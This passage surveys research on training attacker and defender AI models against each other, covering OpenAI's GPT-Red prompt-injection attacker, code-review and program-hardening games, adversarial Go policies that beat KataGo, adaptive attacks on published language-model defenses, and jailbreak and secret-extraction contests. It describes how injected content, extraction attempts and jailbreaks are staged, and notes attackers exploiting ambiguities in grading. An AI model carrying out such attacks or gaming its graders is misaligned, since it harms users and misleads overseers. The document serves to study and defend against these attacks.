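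Another possible design requires the reviewer to repair the code as well as flag it. *CyberDual* (2026) sets AI attackers against such AI reviewers on changes to real software. A reviewer succeeds if its revised code builds and stops the attack, without undoing the whole change or interfering with the tool that reports crashes. Three models played both roles, and their attacks succeeded in 7 to 9% of opportunities. The paper proposes using these results as training rewards, and adding harmless changes so that a reviewer cannot win by deleting code indiscriminately. The researchers did not run that training, so whether it would produce better reviewers is unknown.

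### Hardening the program instead of the model

Huang and colleagues used a method called RvB to harden a pharmacy management program. RvB also decides the winner by running code, but it doesn't train any models. In each round, the attacking agent probes the program and writes a report naming the vulnerable file, the faulty code and the cause. The defending agent uses the report to write a patch, then restarts the program to check that it works. If the patch fails, the defender can try up to three more times.

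RvB's defense success rate started below that of the cooperating agents, overtook it in the third round at 80%, and reached 90% in the fifth. The number of successful exploits also rose from 5 to 7, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the attacker improved. This is weak evidence because the count is cumulative, so an attacker of constant ability could find two more exploits just by having more rounds.

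There is stronger evidence that RvB's repairs were less destructive. They caused no disruptions, compared with rates of up to 60% for the cooperating agents. RvB also used 18% fewer tokens. The researchers attribute both results to the attacker's precise reports, which showed the defender where to look. If that is right, a friendly tester who supplied the same reports might have helped just as much. The experiment did not test this, so it does not show that an adversary was necessary.

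*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RvB beat the cooperating agents with several underlying models. It comes from the same laboratory and gives the same headline figures, so it adds little independent confirmation.

Huang and colleagues also used RvB to improve a guardrail, a set of rules for blocking jailbreaks. After each round, a language model studied the successful attacks and added rules against them. The guardrail stopped none of the harmful requests at first and 45% in the fourth round. By then, successful attacks took an average of 11.1 attempts, up from 1.5, and the guardrail still blocked very few harmless requests.

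On JailbreakBench, a published set of jailbreak tests, the guardrail's success rate rose from 96% to 99%. The original guardrail had scored almost perfectly on this fixed test even though it failed every time against an attacker that could keep trying.

RvB hardens the pharmacy program and the guardrail but leaves the agents that work on them unchanged, so the agents would have to start over on a new program. The patches and rules can still fit the attacks too closely. Pahwa and colleagues instead trained the reviewer and left the applications unchanged. Their reviewer can apply what it learned to other software, although its gains there were much smaller than on the application it trained on.

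*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) applies program hardening to robots. Coding agents write attack and defense programs for simulated vehicles and robots, then revise them after seeing the results and the opponent's code. Each defense program faces several attackers separately, so the defending agent cannot tailor it to just one.

Pahwa and colleagues also tested how much agents could learn without changing their weights. They let the agents keep written lessons from earlier rounds and add the most useful ones to their instructions. In these experiments, the lessons helped a little, but changing the weights helped considerably more. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the lessons gave 60.5% balanced accuracy on unseen applications, compared with 64.8% for the full training method. With lessons, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's much more capable general-purpose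 model, improved from 58.9% to 60.4%.

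## OpenAI's large-scale attacker training and GPT-5.6

The training experiments described so far mostly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. In July 2026, OpenAI reported using joint training at commercial scale. It trained an attacker called GPT-Red by self-play against many defenders, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of models it released that month. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run.

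GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 did not train against each other. The self-play runs are evidence about how joint training affects an attacker and its practice opponents. GPT-5.6's test results show how well a defender holds up after learning from such an attacker's attacks.

### The game and its rewards

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Many of its tasks were ordinary training exercises for AI agents, such as searching the web, reading email or writing code. In each round, the training program picked a task, a defender and a place where outside material entered the task, such as the body of an email. It gave the attacker a goal, for example to make the defender leak simulated private data. The attacker could try drafts on the defender, but only its final attack counted. The program inserted that attack, the defender continued the task, and both models learned from the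 result.

When the attack is hidden in outside material, the attacker earns a reward for a valid attack that achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task. If the defender ignores the attack but fails the task, neither side succeeds, so the defender can't do well by giving up on the task.

Other tasks use different rewards. When the attacker writes directly to the defender in a chat, a program checks whether the defender broke one of its standing instructions, and one side's gain is often the other's loss. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it.

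GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a small set of unprotected files, because an attacker that could rewrite everything the defender reads would win easily and teach the defender very little. Programs and language models check that each attack stays within these limits, and invalid attacks get no reward. For jailbreaks, they also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have and attacks that already contain the harmful material.

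The attackers still found weaknesses in the grading. In one training run, the attacker specialized in short messages that exploited ambiguities in a task's rules or in the program that scored it. Scoring with an ordinary program therefore doesn't remove the problem of mistaken judges. For later tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI revised the grading to remove ambiguity and make it harder to game, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model.

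### Evidence on narrow attackers

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as attackers trained alone had done in the small-model studies. OpenAI found that adding defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's weaknesses.

The researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, then replayed the attacks that had beaten each one against the other eight. Some of these attacks failed. This is reasonable evidence that the attacker had learned several strategies, but it also means that some of its attacks were specific to one model. All nine defenders were frozen, so the variety came from having several opponents rather than from those opponents learning.

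OpenAI also tried training only the attacker. Attackers trained this way improved mainly against the defender they practiced on, did worse against unseen defenders, and were more likely to collapse into a few strategies. OpenAI describes the attacker-only and single-defender results in a few sentences without numbers, so the results indicate the direction of the effects but not their size.

In one controlled self-play run, OpenAI used an internal model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals as the attacker, and a smaller model from the GPT-5 series as the defender. The attack success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to stop it. OpenAI calls these dynamics healthy, but the endless cycle among three families of attack would produce the same rises and falls.

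A cross-play table, which gives the results for every saved attacker against every saved defender, can help distinguish progress from cycling. In OpenAI's table, later attackers did better against nearly all the saved defenders, old and new. If the attacker had merely been cycling, a late version would often have lost to an early defender that happened to block its current attack. More complicated attacks also appeared only late in training, which suggests that the attacker was building on what it had learned.

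However, all these attackers and defenders came from one run. Nolfi and Floreano's Hall of Fame robots also did well against their own historical opponents but tended to lose to robots from elsewhere. The table is therefore better evidence against forgetting than for general skill.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red's general skill on unfamiliar scenarios, using an internal copy of the environments from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

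Part of that gap comes from being able to practice on the defender. An ordinary GPT-5.5 limited to one attack did about as well as the humans, and did much better once it could test drafts first. GPT-Red did better still, so its training evidently helped too. The researchers caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-Red continued to make progress after GPT-5.5 stalled. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

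### Learning attackers compared with frozen ones

OpenAI used the same small-scale setting to compare three ways of training a defender. One defender faced a frozen attacker, another faced a frozen attacker that could try drafts first, and the third faced an attacker that learned through self-play. The third defender improved fastest on direct prompt injection tests left out of training and ended up the most robust.

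This is OpenAI's most relevant experiment on whether the attacker needs to keep learning. Its result agrees more with the code-review experiments than with AdvGame, where a frozen attacker produced most of the improvement. OpenAI presents the comparison as a chart and does not state how large the difference was.

The tests may also have favored self-play. They appear to be the same six sets of direct attacks that OpenAI later used on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's own automated attackers produced five of them. Practicing against a trained attacker probably exposes a defender to attacks more like those five sets than practicing against an untrained one does.

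OpenAI says that GPT-Red finished training before it generated attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on. Those attacks could become less effective as GPT-5.6 learned, but GPT-Red's weights did not change in response.

Over several releases, the process looks more like training in turns. OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors to train every new production model since GPT-5.2, according to its paper, or GPT-5.3, according to its blog post. GPT-Red then trained against a set of past models up to GPT-5.5. As in policy-space response oracles, new players train against a saved collection of old ones, although OpenAI doesn't describe computing an equilibrium to choose opponents.

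It is hard to tell how much of GPT-5.6's robustness came from GPT-Red. OpenAI reports no results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, and the model differs from its predecessors in many other ways. Its largest reported gain was on a class of direct attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. GPT-5.1 stopped 5.2% of these and GPT-5.6 stopped 95.9%. Training on similar attacks is the obvious explanation, but the gain is weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist attacks nobody has discovered yet.

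### GPT-5.6's results by distance from training

A test can differ from training in its tasks, its attacker or both. The table orders OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 on indirect prompt injection, meaning attacks hidden in outside material, from most to least similar to its training:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacks withheld from training | GPT-Red | Familiar | 50% to 89% stopped, across this row and the next |
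| Withheld datasets, and all agentic coding tasks | Automated attackers | New datasets or a new field | As above |
| New attacks in the contest scenarios | GPT-Red, able to try drafts | New | Below 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Saved attacks from the contest | People | New | All stopped, after correcting one grading error |

For the test in the first row, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had beaten a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For the test in the second row, they withheld one dataset from each field, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. Both tests are useful for checking whether a defender can handle harder attacks or new tasks, but neither uses an independent attacker.

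GPT-5.6 scores better on the tests lower in the table even though they are further from its training, probably because their attacks are weaker. OpenAI selected the attacks in the first row for their strength, while the human contestants wrote theirs for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 stopped all of these human attacks, but a person who could study its responses might find a new one that works.

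Selecting strong attacks also raises the proportion of grading errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks have a faulty grader that always records a success. All 20 will rank in the stronger half, so 4% of the attacks in that half have a faulty grader, compared with 2% overall. OpenAI acknowledges that such noise prevents any model from reaching 100% on some tests. The noise also makes the 50% to 89% range somewhat pessimistic.

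The figure of less than 4% isn't directly comparable to the 84% that GPT-Red achieved against GPT-5.1, because the 84% is a share of scenarios and the lower figure is a share of individual attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, as 3.77%. OpenAI calculates this rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of times the attacker queried the defender.

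Suppose GPT-Red needed 26 queries to find a working attack in each scenario and then stopped. Its success rate would be 1/26, or about 3.8%. The rate would be about the same if it succeeded on every query in 3.8% of the scenarios and never in the others. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the difference matters to a developer deciding whether to deploy the target model.

Direct attacks succeeded far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of those GPT-Red generated. In a separate test on saved attacks from the class where GPT-5.6 had improved most, 4.1% still succeeded.

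The system card also gives results on a fixed collection of known attacks involving search and other tools. GPT-5.1 stopped 42.3% of these, GPT-5.4 stopped 69.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 91.0%. The 9% that still worked against Sol is more than twice the success rate of GPT-Red's new attacks on the contest scenarios. The GPT-5.6 models' ranking also depends on the test. Luna, the smallest of them, had the lowest failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, at 2.94%, but the highest against the known attacks, at 10.3%.

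GPT-5.6's gains did not clearly extend to jailbreaks. In tests where an attacker could adapt over several turns, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results directional because it was still revising the tests. The results are consistent with how OpenAI trained GPT-Red, which was trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than on prompt injection. The improvement appears fairly specific to the kind of attack GPT-5.6 was trained against.

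OpenAI says its tests showed that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that its safety gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests by default. The announcement gives no figures for the over-refusal tests. It would be useful to know what these tests contained and how the model scored, because some defenders in the small-model studies passed one over-refusal test and did badly on another.

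### An outside test and the next models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for GPT-5.6's successor, includes the closest thing to an independent test of GPT-5.6. Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its contests in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. In an estimated 27.0% of scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol failed at least once within 15 attempts.

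This is much worse than the perfect score on the older human attacks. Allowing 15 attempts accounts for some of the difference, and the newer attacks may be harder or cover kinds of task that the older contest did not. In any case, the perfect score was a poor predictor of how GPT-5.6 would do against the next collection of attacks.

The test was not fully independent. Gray Swan is a separate company, but it ran the evaluation with OpenAI, which published the results, and OpenAI employees are among the coauthors of the paper on the earlier contest. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't measure what a determined attacker could do by adapting to GPT-5.6.

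OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A smaller set of results is available for GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation, in Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better:

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, per attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
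| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red's attack success rate fell by a factor of 18, while the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell by a factor of only about 3. The different ways of counting successes don't seem to explain this gap. If the 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which still differ by a factor of only 3.5.

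We would expect this pattern if part of the improvement were specific to GPT-Red, the attacker used in OpenAI's training approach. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the two tests also use different tasks, and attempts on the same scenario are unlikely to be independent. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so some of the improvement on its attacks may have come from those safeguards. If so, the model itself improved by less than a factor of 3 on outside attacks, and the gap between the two tests would be wider.

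Still, 8.5% is a real improvement over 27.0%, and Astra also made some progress against unfamiliar attackers in jailbreak tests. One test used attackers that adapted over several turns and were not used to generate Astra's training data. OpenAI describes them as "quite different" from the training attackers and reports that Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. These tests measure general robustness better than more testing against GPT-Red would, although OpenAI built the held-out attackers too.

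GPT-6 Sol improved much less than Astra. Its failure rate on indirect attacks was about 14 times Astra's and only a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both GPT-6 models stopped 99.99% of direct attacks, so the indirect tests are now more informative.

Later models do not necessarily keep these gains. OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had declined in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, and adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. This account comes from Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

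## Tests by attackers from outside the training

GPT-6 Astra improved much more against OpenAI's own attacker than against the attacks Gray Swan collected. Attackers from a defender's own training run share its rewards and judges, so they may miss the same weaknesses that the defender never learned to cover. An outside attacker who can study the finished defender is less likely to miss them, and gives the strongest test of whether joint training generalized.

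A valid success by an outside attacker proves that the defender has a weakness, while a failure may only mean that the attacker lacked skill, time or luck. If an attacker succeeds on average once in 200 attempts, 100 independent attempts will all fail about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰), and the attacker needs about 600 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. Even 600 failures are little evidence of how the defender would handle kinds of attack that weren't tried.

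### Attackers that beat superhuman Go programs

Go gives the clearest evidence. One player's win is the other's loss, and the rules decide who won, so neither over-refusal nor a mistaken judge can distort the result. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had become superhuman through self-play.

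The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained an attacker by having it play against that copy. The attacker started from random weights and learned only how to beat this opponent. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights. The researchers began with weak versions of KataGo, to give the attacker a chance of winning early on, and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

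The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, meaning it didn't look ahead before each move as Go programs normally do. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers added a rule that prevented this, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired KataGo with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when it searched with 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one step of the search, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. An unrepaired KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

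Both attackers beat KataGo but play Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. The amateurs lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle like the one among the three families of attack. The second attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Self-play had not removed this weakness, even though it was general enough for a person to learn to exploit.

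### Defenses that failed against new Go attackers

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. By May 2023 this had stopped the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo searching with just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

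In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defense, along with two other defenses. One of the two was a form of joint training with nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The other defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

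The table gives the win rates of attackers that the defender had not met in training:

| Defender | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Attacker with a new strategy | 512 | 91% |
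| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defender did well on the measures available during training. Each version quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just faced, and the final version beat all the earlier attackers. In the cross-play table, later versions of each side beat older versions of the other, with no sign of cycling. OpenAI's table for GPT-Red's small-scale run and the matches between saved code reviewers show similar progress. But the separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the defender at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of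 the compute used for the defender.

The same experiment shows that a failed attack can be misleading. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the program searched at 4,096 visits. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that deeper search made the program safe. The ninth attacker, which had trained for longer, won 42% even when the program used 16 times as much search. Some attackers in the series also did badly against the defenders they trained on. Since the ninth attacker could beat all the same defenders, Tseng and colleagues concluded that those attackers had got stuck.

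Training against attackers made the defender harder to beat when it searched deeply, but helped much less when it searched little. At 256 visits, the separately trained attacker was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). The original attacker had taken longer to learn to exploit undefended KataGo.

Most of the new attackers still used rings, but the rings differed in size, location and the stones inside. A human can handle these variations about equally easily, but the defenders' training did not carry over smoothly from one to the next. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it, so the convolutional design is an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way may give a program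 little reason to explore unusual positions. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a program against more varied opponents.

### Published language-model defenses under adaptive attack

Language-model defenses have fared no better against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained on examples of prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96% with tailored attacks. PIGuard, a filter that resisted better than most, let through 71% of them.

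Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. Their success rates don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, but they show that the original low rates reflected weak tests. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

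The results are less direct evidence about joint training, because several of the 12 defenses were instructions or filters, and the three that trained a model on attacks did not train it against an opponent that kept learning. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training has produced meaningful robustness only when the program searches for new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for. This supports training against an adapting attacker, but the limit to those kinds of attack also predicts the Go results. Data Sentinel, the closest of the 12 to joint training, also failed, even though its developers had tuned its detector against simulated attackers that tried to evade it.

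The researchers also ran a contest against some of the defenses, with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants together broke every one, while an automated search broke 69%. But people are no longer reliably the stronger testers, since GPT-Red found working attacks in far more of Gray Swan's contest scenarios than human attackers did.

### The 2024 SaTML contest

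Competitions bring in many attackers who have prepared independently. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes a contest in which the flag was a six-character secret in a language model's instructions. Defenders could add instructions and two filters on the model's output, each limited to 512 characters. They could not change the weights of the two available models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

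To pass the utility requirement, a defended model had to keep answering ordinary questions from two published benchmarks. The organizers set lenient thresholds but also inspected the defenses and tested them in conversation. They accepted 44 of 72 defenses.

The defenders had to finish before the attacks began. They could test their own work and guess what others would try, but they could not respond to a successful attack. The attackers could not see the instructions or filters, although unlimited practice let the best of them work out how a defense operated. A defense's value started at 1 and fell by 15% each time another team extracted its secret. A successful attacker started with 1,050 points for each secret and lost 50 for every scored conversation it had used. The organizers added a bonus for the first teams to succeed, then multiplied the total by the defense's remaining value. A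 team that broke a defense first, in three conversations, would earn

(1,050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85² ≈ 795

if one other team also broke it. These rules reward efficient attacks and make the hardest defenses worth the most.

Attackers broke all 44 defenses at least once, although only 4% of the 137,063 recorded conversations ended with a correct secret. The 4% figure makes the defenses look much safer than they were against a persistent attacker. Only 35 of the 65 attacking teams extracted any secret, so a defender tested by one randomly chosen team could easily have looked secure.

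### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge came closer to joint training, because both sides could improve between rounds. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes its first edition, in which five university teams built automated attackers and five built safe coding assistants. Every attacker held 200 conversations of up to five prompts with every defender, for a total of 5,000 per tournament. The attacker won a conversation if the assistant wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack.

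All the defenders started from an 8-billion-parameter model that Amazon had built for the contest, so no attacker could practice on a private copy. After the first tournament, the organizers added 200 unscored conversations per pairing before each scored round. Attack programs could adapt automatically based on these conversations, but nobody could retrain or edit a system by hand until the scored round was over. Teams could use the data from their own matches to prepare for the next tournament. The organizers shuffled the identities each time to discourage teams from preparing for a particular opponent.

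Amazon tested each assistant on held-out tasks and sharply reduced its defense score if it had become less useful than the original model. It also reduced an attacker's score if its successful attacks resembled each other, which discouraged the repetition that mode collapse produces.

The judging was less exact than checking for a captured flag. A static analysis program looked for security flaws in the code, and panels of three cybersecurity experts judged the remaining conversations. To make the experts' work manageable, Amazon counted any code an assistant gave in reply to a malicious request as a successful attack, so some successes may have involved only harmless code. As in the code-review experiments, some of the flaws that static analysis reported may also have been impossible to exploit.

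SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025) reports that a team from the University of Illinois won as defenders and one from Purdue University won as attackers. The defenders' win doesn't establish how robust their assistant was, because Amazon compared defenders by their average success. A defender that stops every attack from four opponents and none from the fifth gets 80%, the same as one that stops 80% of each opponent's attacks. But an attacker who knew the first defender's weakness could beat it every time. The format is still a promising source of varied opponents, and Amazon's *Call for Proposals* keeps five teams against five for a second edition.

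### The indirect prompt injection contest

A third contest tested models that companies had already released. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an AI agent an ordinary task, such as sorting email, and let the attacker write part of the material the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of this.

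The attackers had several advantages. They could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could try many drafts before submitting one for judging. They did not know which model they were attacking, because the organizers gave the models random names. The developers of several models had helped design the scenarios but could not update their models in response to attacks during the contest. The scoring covered only the attacks and did not separately require the models to remain useful. That omission matters less for commercial products than for a defense built to win a contest.

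Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of leveling off, partly because people reused attacks that already worked. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

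Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. This suggests that in joint training, an attacker that has practiced only on weak defenders will be a poor test of a strong one. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so an attack that has worked once may not work reliably.

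The organizers give each developer the attack data for its models. This helps improve later models but makes the old attacks less useful as an outside test. GPT-5.6 stopped all of these attacks. Gray Swan has continued the contest, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds through August 2026.

### Whether a more diverse population would help

One largely correct reply to the Go results and to Nasr and colleagues is that these defenders never faced a diverse population of attackers. KataGo learned mainly from games against itself, the nine-round defender faced a series of attackers, each developed from the one before, and many of the language-model defenses had faced only known attacks. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest policy-space response oracles and other population methods as possible remedies, but neither group tested them.

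Tseng and colleagues also found that the defender needed little compute to learn to resist any one fixed attack. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took about 18 times as much compute as training the defender. If researchers could find attacks with less compute, a defender could train against many more of them and might eventually learn to resist the important ones.

Even a large population of attackers may lack variety. The nine-round defender faced a series of attackers that all used rings, and still failed against another ring attacker. The population of four code attackers improved results on unfamiliar applications, but all four started from the same model and were trained by the same method. Independent teams like those in the Nova challenge are probably more varied, but they cost far more to assemble and produce far fewer attacks.

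OpenAI also used diversity differently from how the reply recommends. GPT-Red practiced against many defenders, which made it a broader attacker, but its attacks all came from one trained model. GPT-6 Astra's better results on Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks don't show that attacks from one model are enough, since KataGo also did well against the original ring attacker before losing to a retrained one.

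In some ways Go should be easier to defend than a language model, because the attacker can choose only legal moves and a program can play more safely against attacks without getting worse at Go. Tseng and colleagues therefore reasonably take the failure of the Go defenses as a warning for more open-ended systems. However, their attackers could practice without limit on a frozen copy of the defender. A company that keeps its model's weights private can limit the number of attempts, watch for repeated attacks, and update the model while an attacker is still learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating Go programs during attacks too, but the programs they tested stayed fixed while the new attackers trained.

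## How to score attackers and defenders that change together

When an attacker and a defender are both learning, an attack success rate that stays at 20% could mean that both are improving, that both have stopped, or that they are cycling through the same strategies. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against earlier opponents), and global progress (against opponents in general, including new ones). A score against the current opponent can show only local progress.

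### Two invented training runs

A cross-play table helps because it includes pairings that did not occur during training. Suppose a developer saves three attackers, A1 to A3, and three defenders, D1 to D3. D1 trained against A1, A2 trained against D1, D2 trained against A2, and so on. The tables give each attacker's success rate against each defender.

In this run, training goes in circles:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
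|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| A2 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| A3 | 50% | 80% | 20% |

In this one, the defender improves:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| A2 | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| A3 | 95% | 80% | 20% |

The training matches went exactly the same way in both runs. Each defender held its current attacker to 20%, and the next attacker then beat that defender 80% of the time. The runs differ only in the four pairings that training skipped. Common measures give these attack success rates against D1, D2 and D3 in turn:

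| Measure | Going in circles | Improving |
|---|---|---|
| Current attacker | 20%, 20%, 20% | 20%, 20%, 20% |
| First attacker, A1 | 20%, 50%, 80% | 20%, 5%, 2% |
| Average of all saved attackers | 50%, 50%, 50% | 65%, 35%, 10% |
| Worst case among saved attackers | 80%, 80%, 80% | 95%, 80%, 20% |

The current attacker's success rate is still useful during training because a rate near 0% or 100% is a sign that one side has little left to learn from. But it doesn't distinguish between the two runs, and it can fall just because the attacker has stopped improving.

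Any real change in a frozen early attacker's success rate must come from the defender. But that attacker tests the defender only against the attacks it can make. In the circular run, the defender looks steadily worse against A1, while A2's success rate falls from 80% to 20% and then rises to 50%. Early attackers also become too easy to stop. In the improving run, A1 beats D3 only 2% of the time, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

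The average over all saved attackers separates the runs clearly, but it depends on which attackers the developer saves. If the circular run's table had ten near-identical copies of A1 instead of one, D1's average would fall to 27.5% and D3's would rise to 72.5%, even though neither defender had changed. The worst case would stay at 80% for both.

The average and the worst case can also show different amounts of progress. From D1 to D2 in the improving run, the average falls from 65% to 35% but the worst case falls only from 95% to 80%, because A3 still beats D2 easily. The worst case matters more to a developer whose opponents can choose their attack. But it is also noisier, because the highest of many measured rates is often high partly by luck.

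Researchers in evolutionary computation have long used tests like these. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes the master tournament, in which Nolfi and Floreano tested their robots against every generation of opponents. Simione and Nolfi ran such a test on simulated robots trained with their own method. The final predators scored about 0.25 against current prey but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, so the score against current prey did not show most of their improvement.

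*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) uses a stricter test, called the dominance tournament, for strategies that can play each other directly. A new champion counts as an advance only if it beats every earlier strategy that passed the test. If the second strategy beats the first, and the third beats the second but loses to the first, the third fails.

### Opponents from outside the run

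All of these measures can miss a weakness if every opponent comes from the same training run. The Go program that trained through nine rounds of attack had encouraging cross-play results, but a separately trained attacker beat it in 81% of games when the program used little search.

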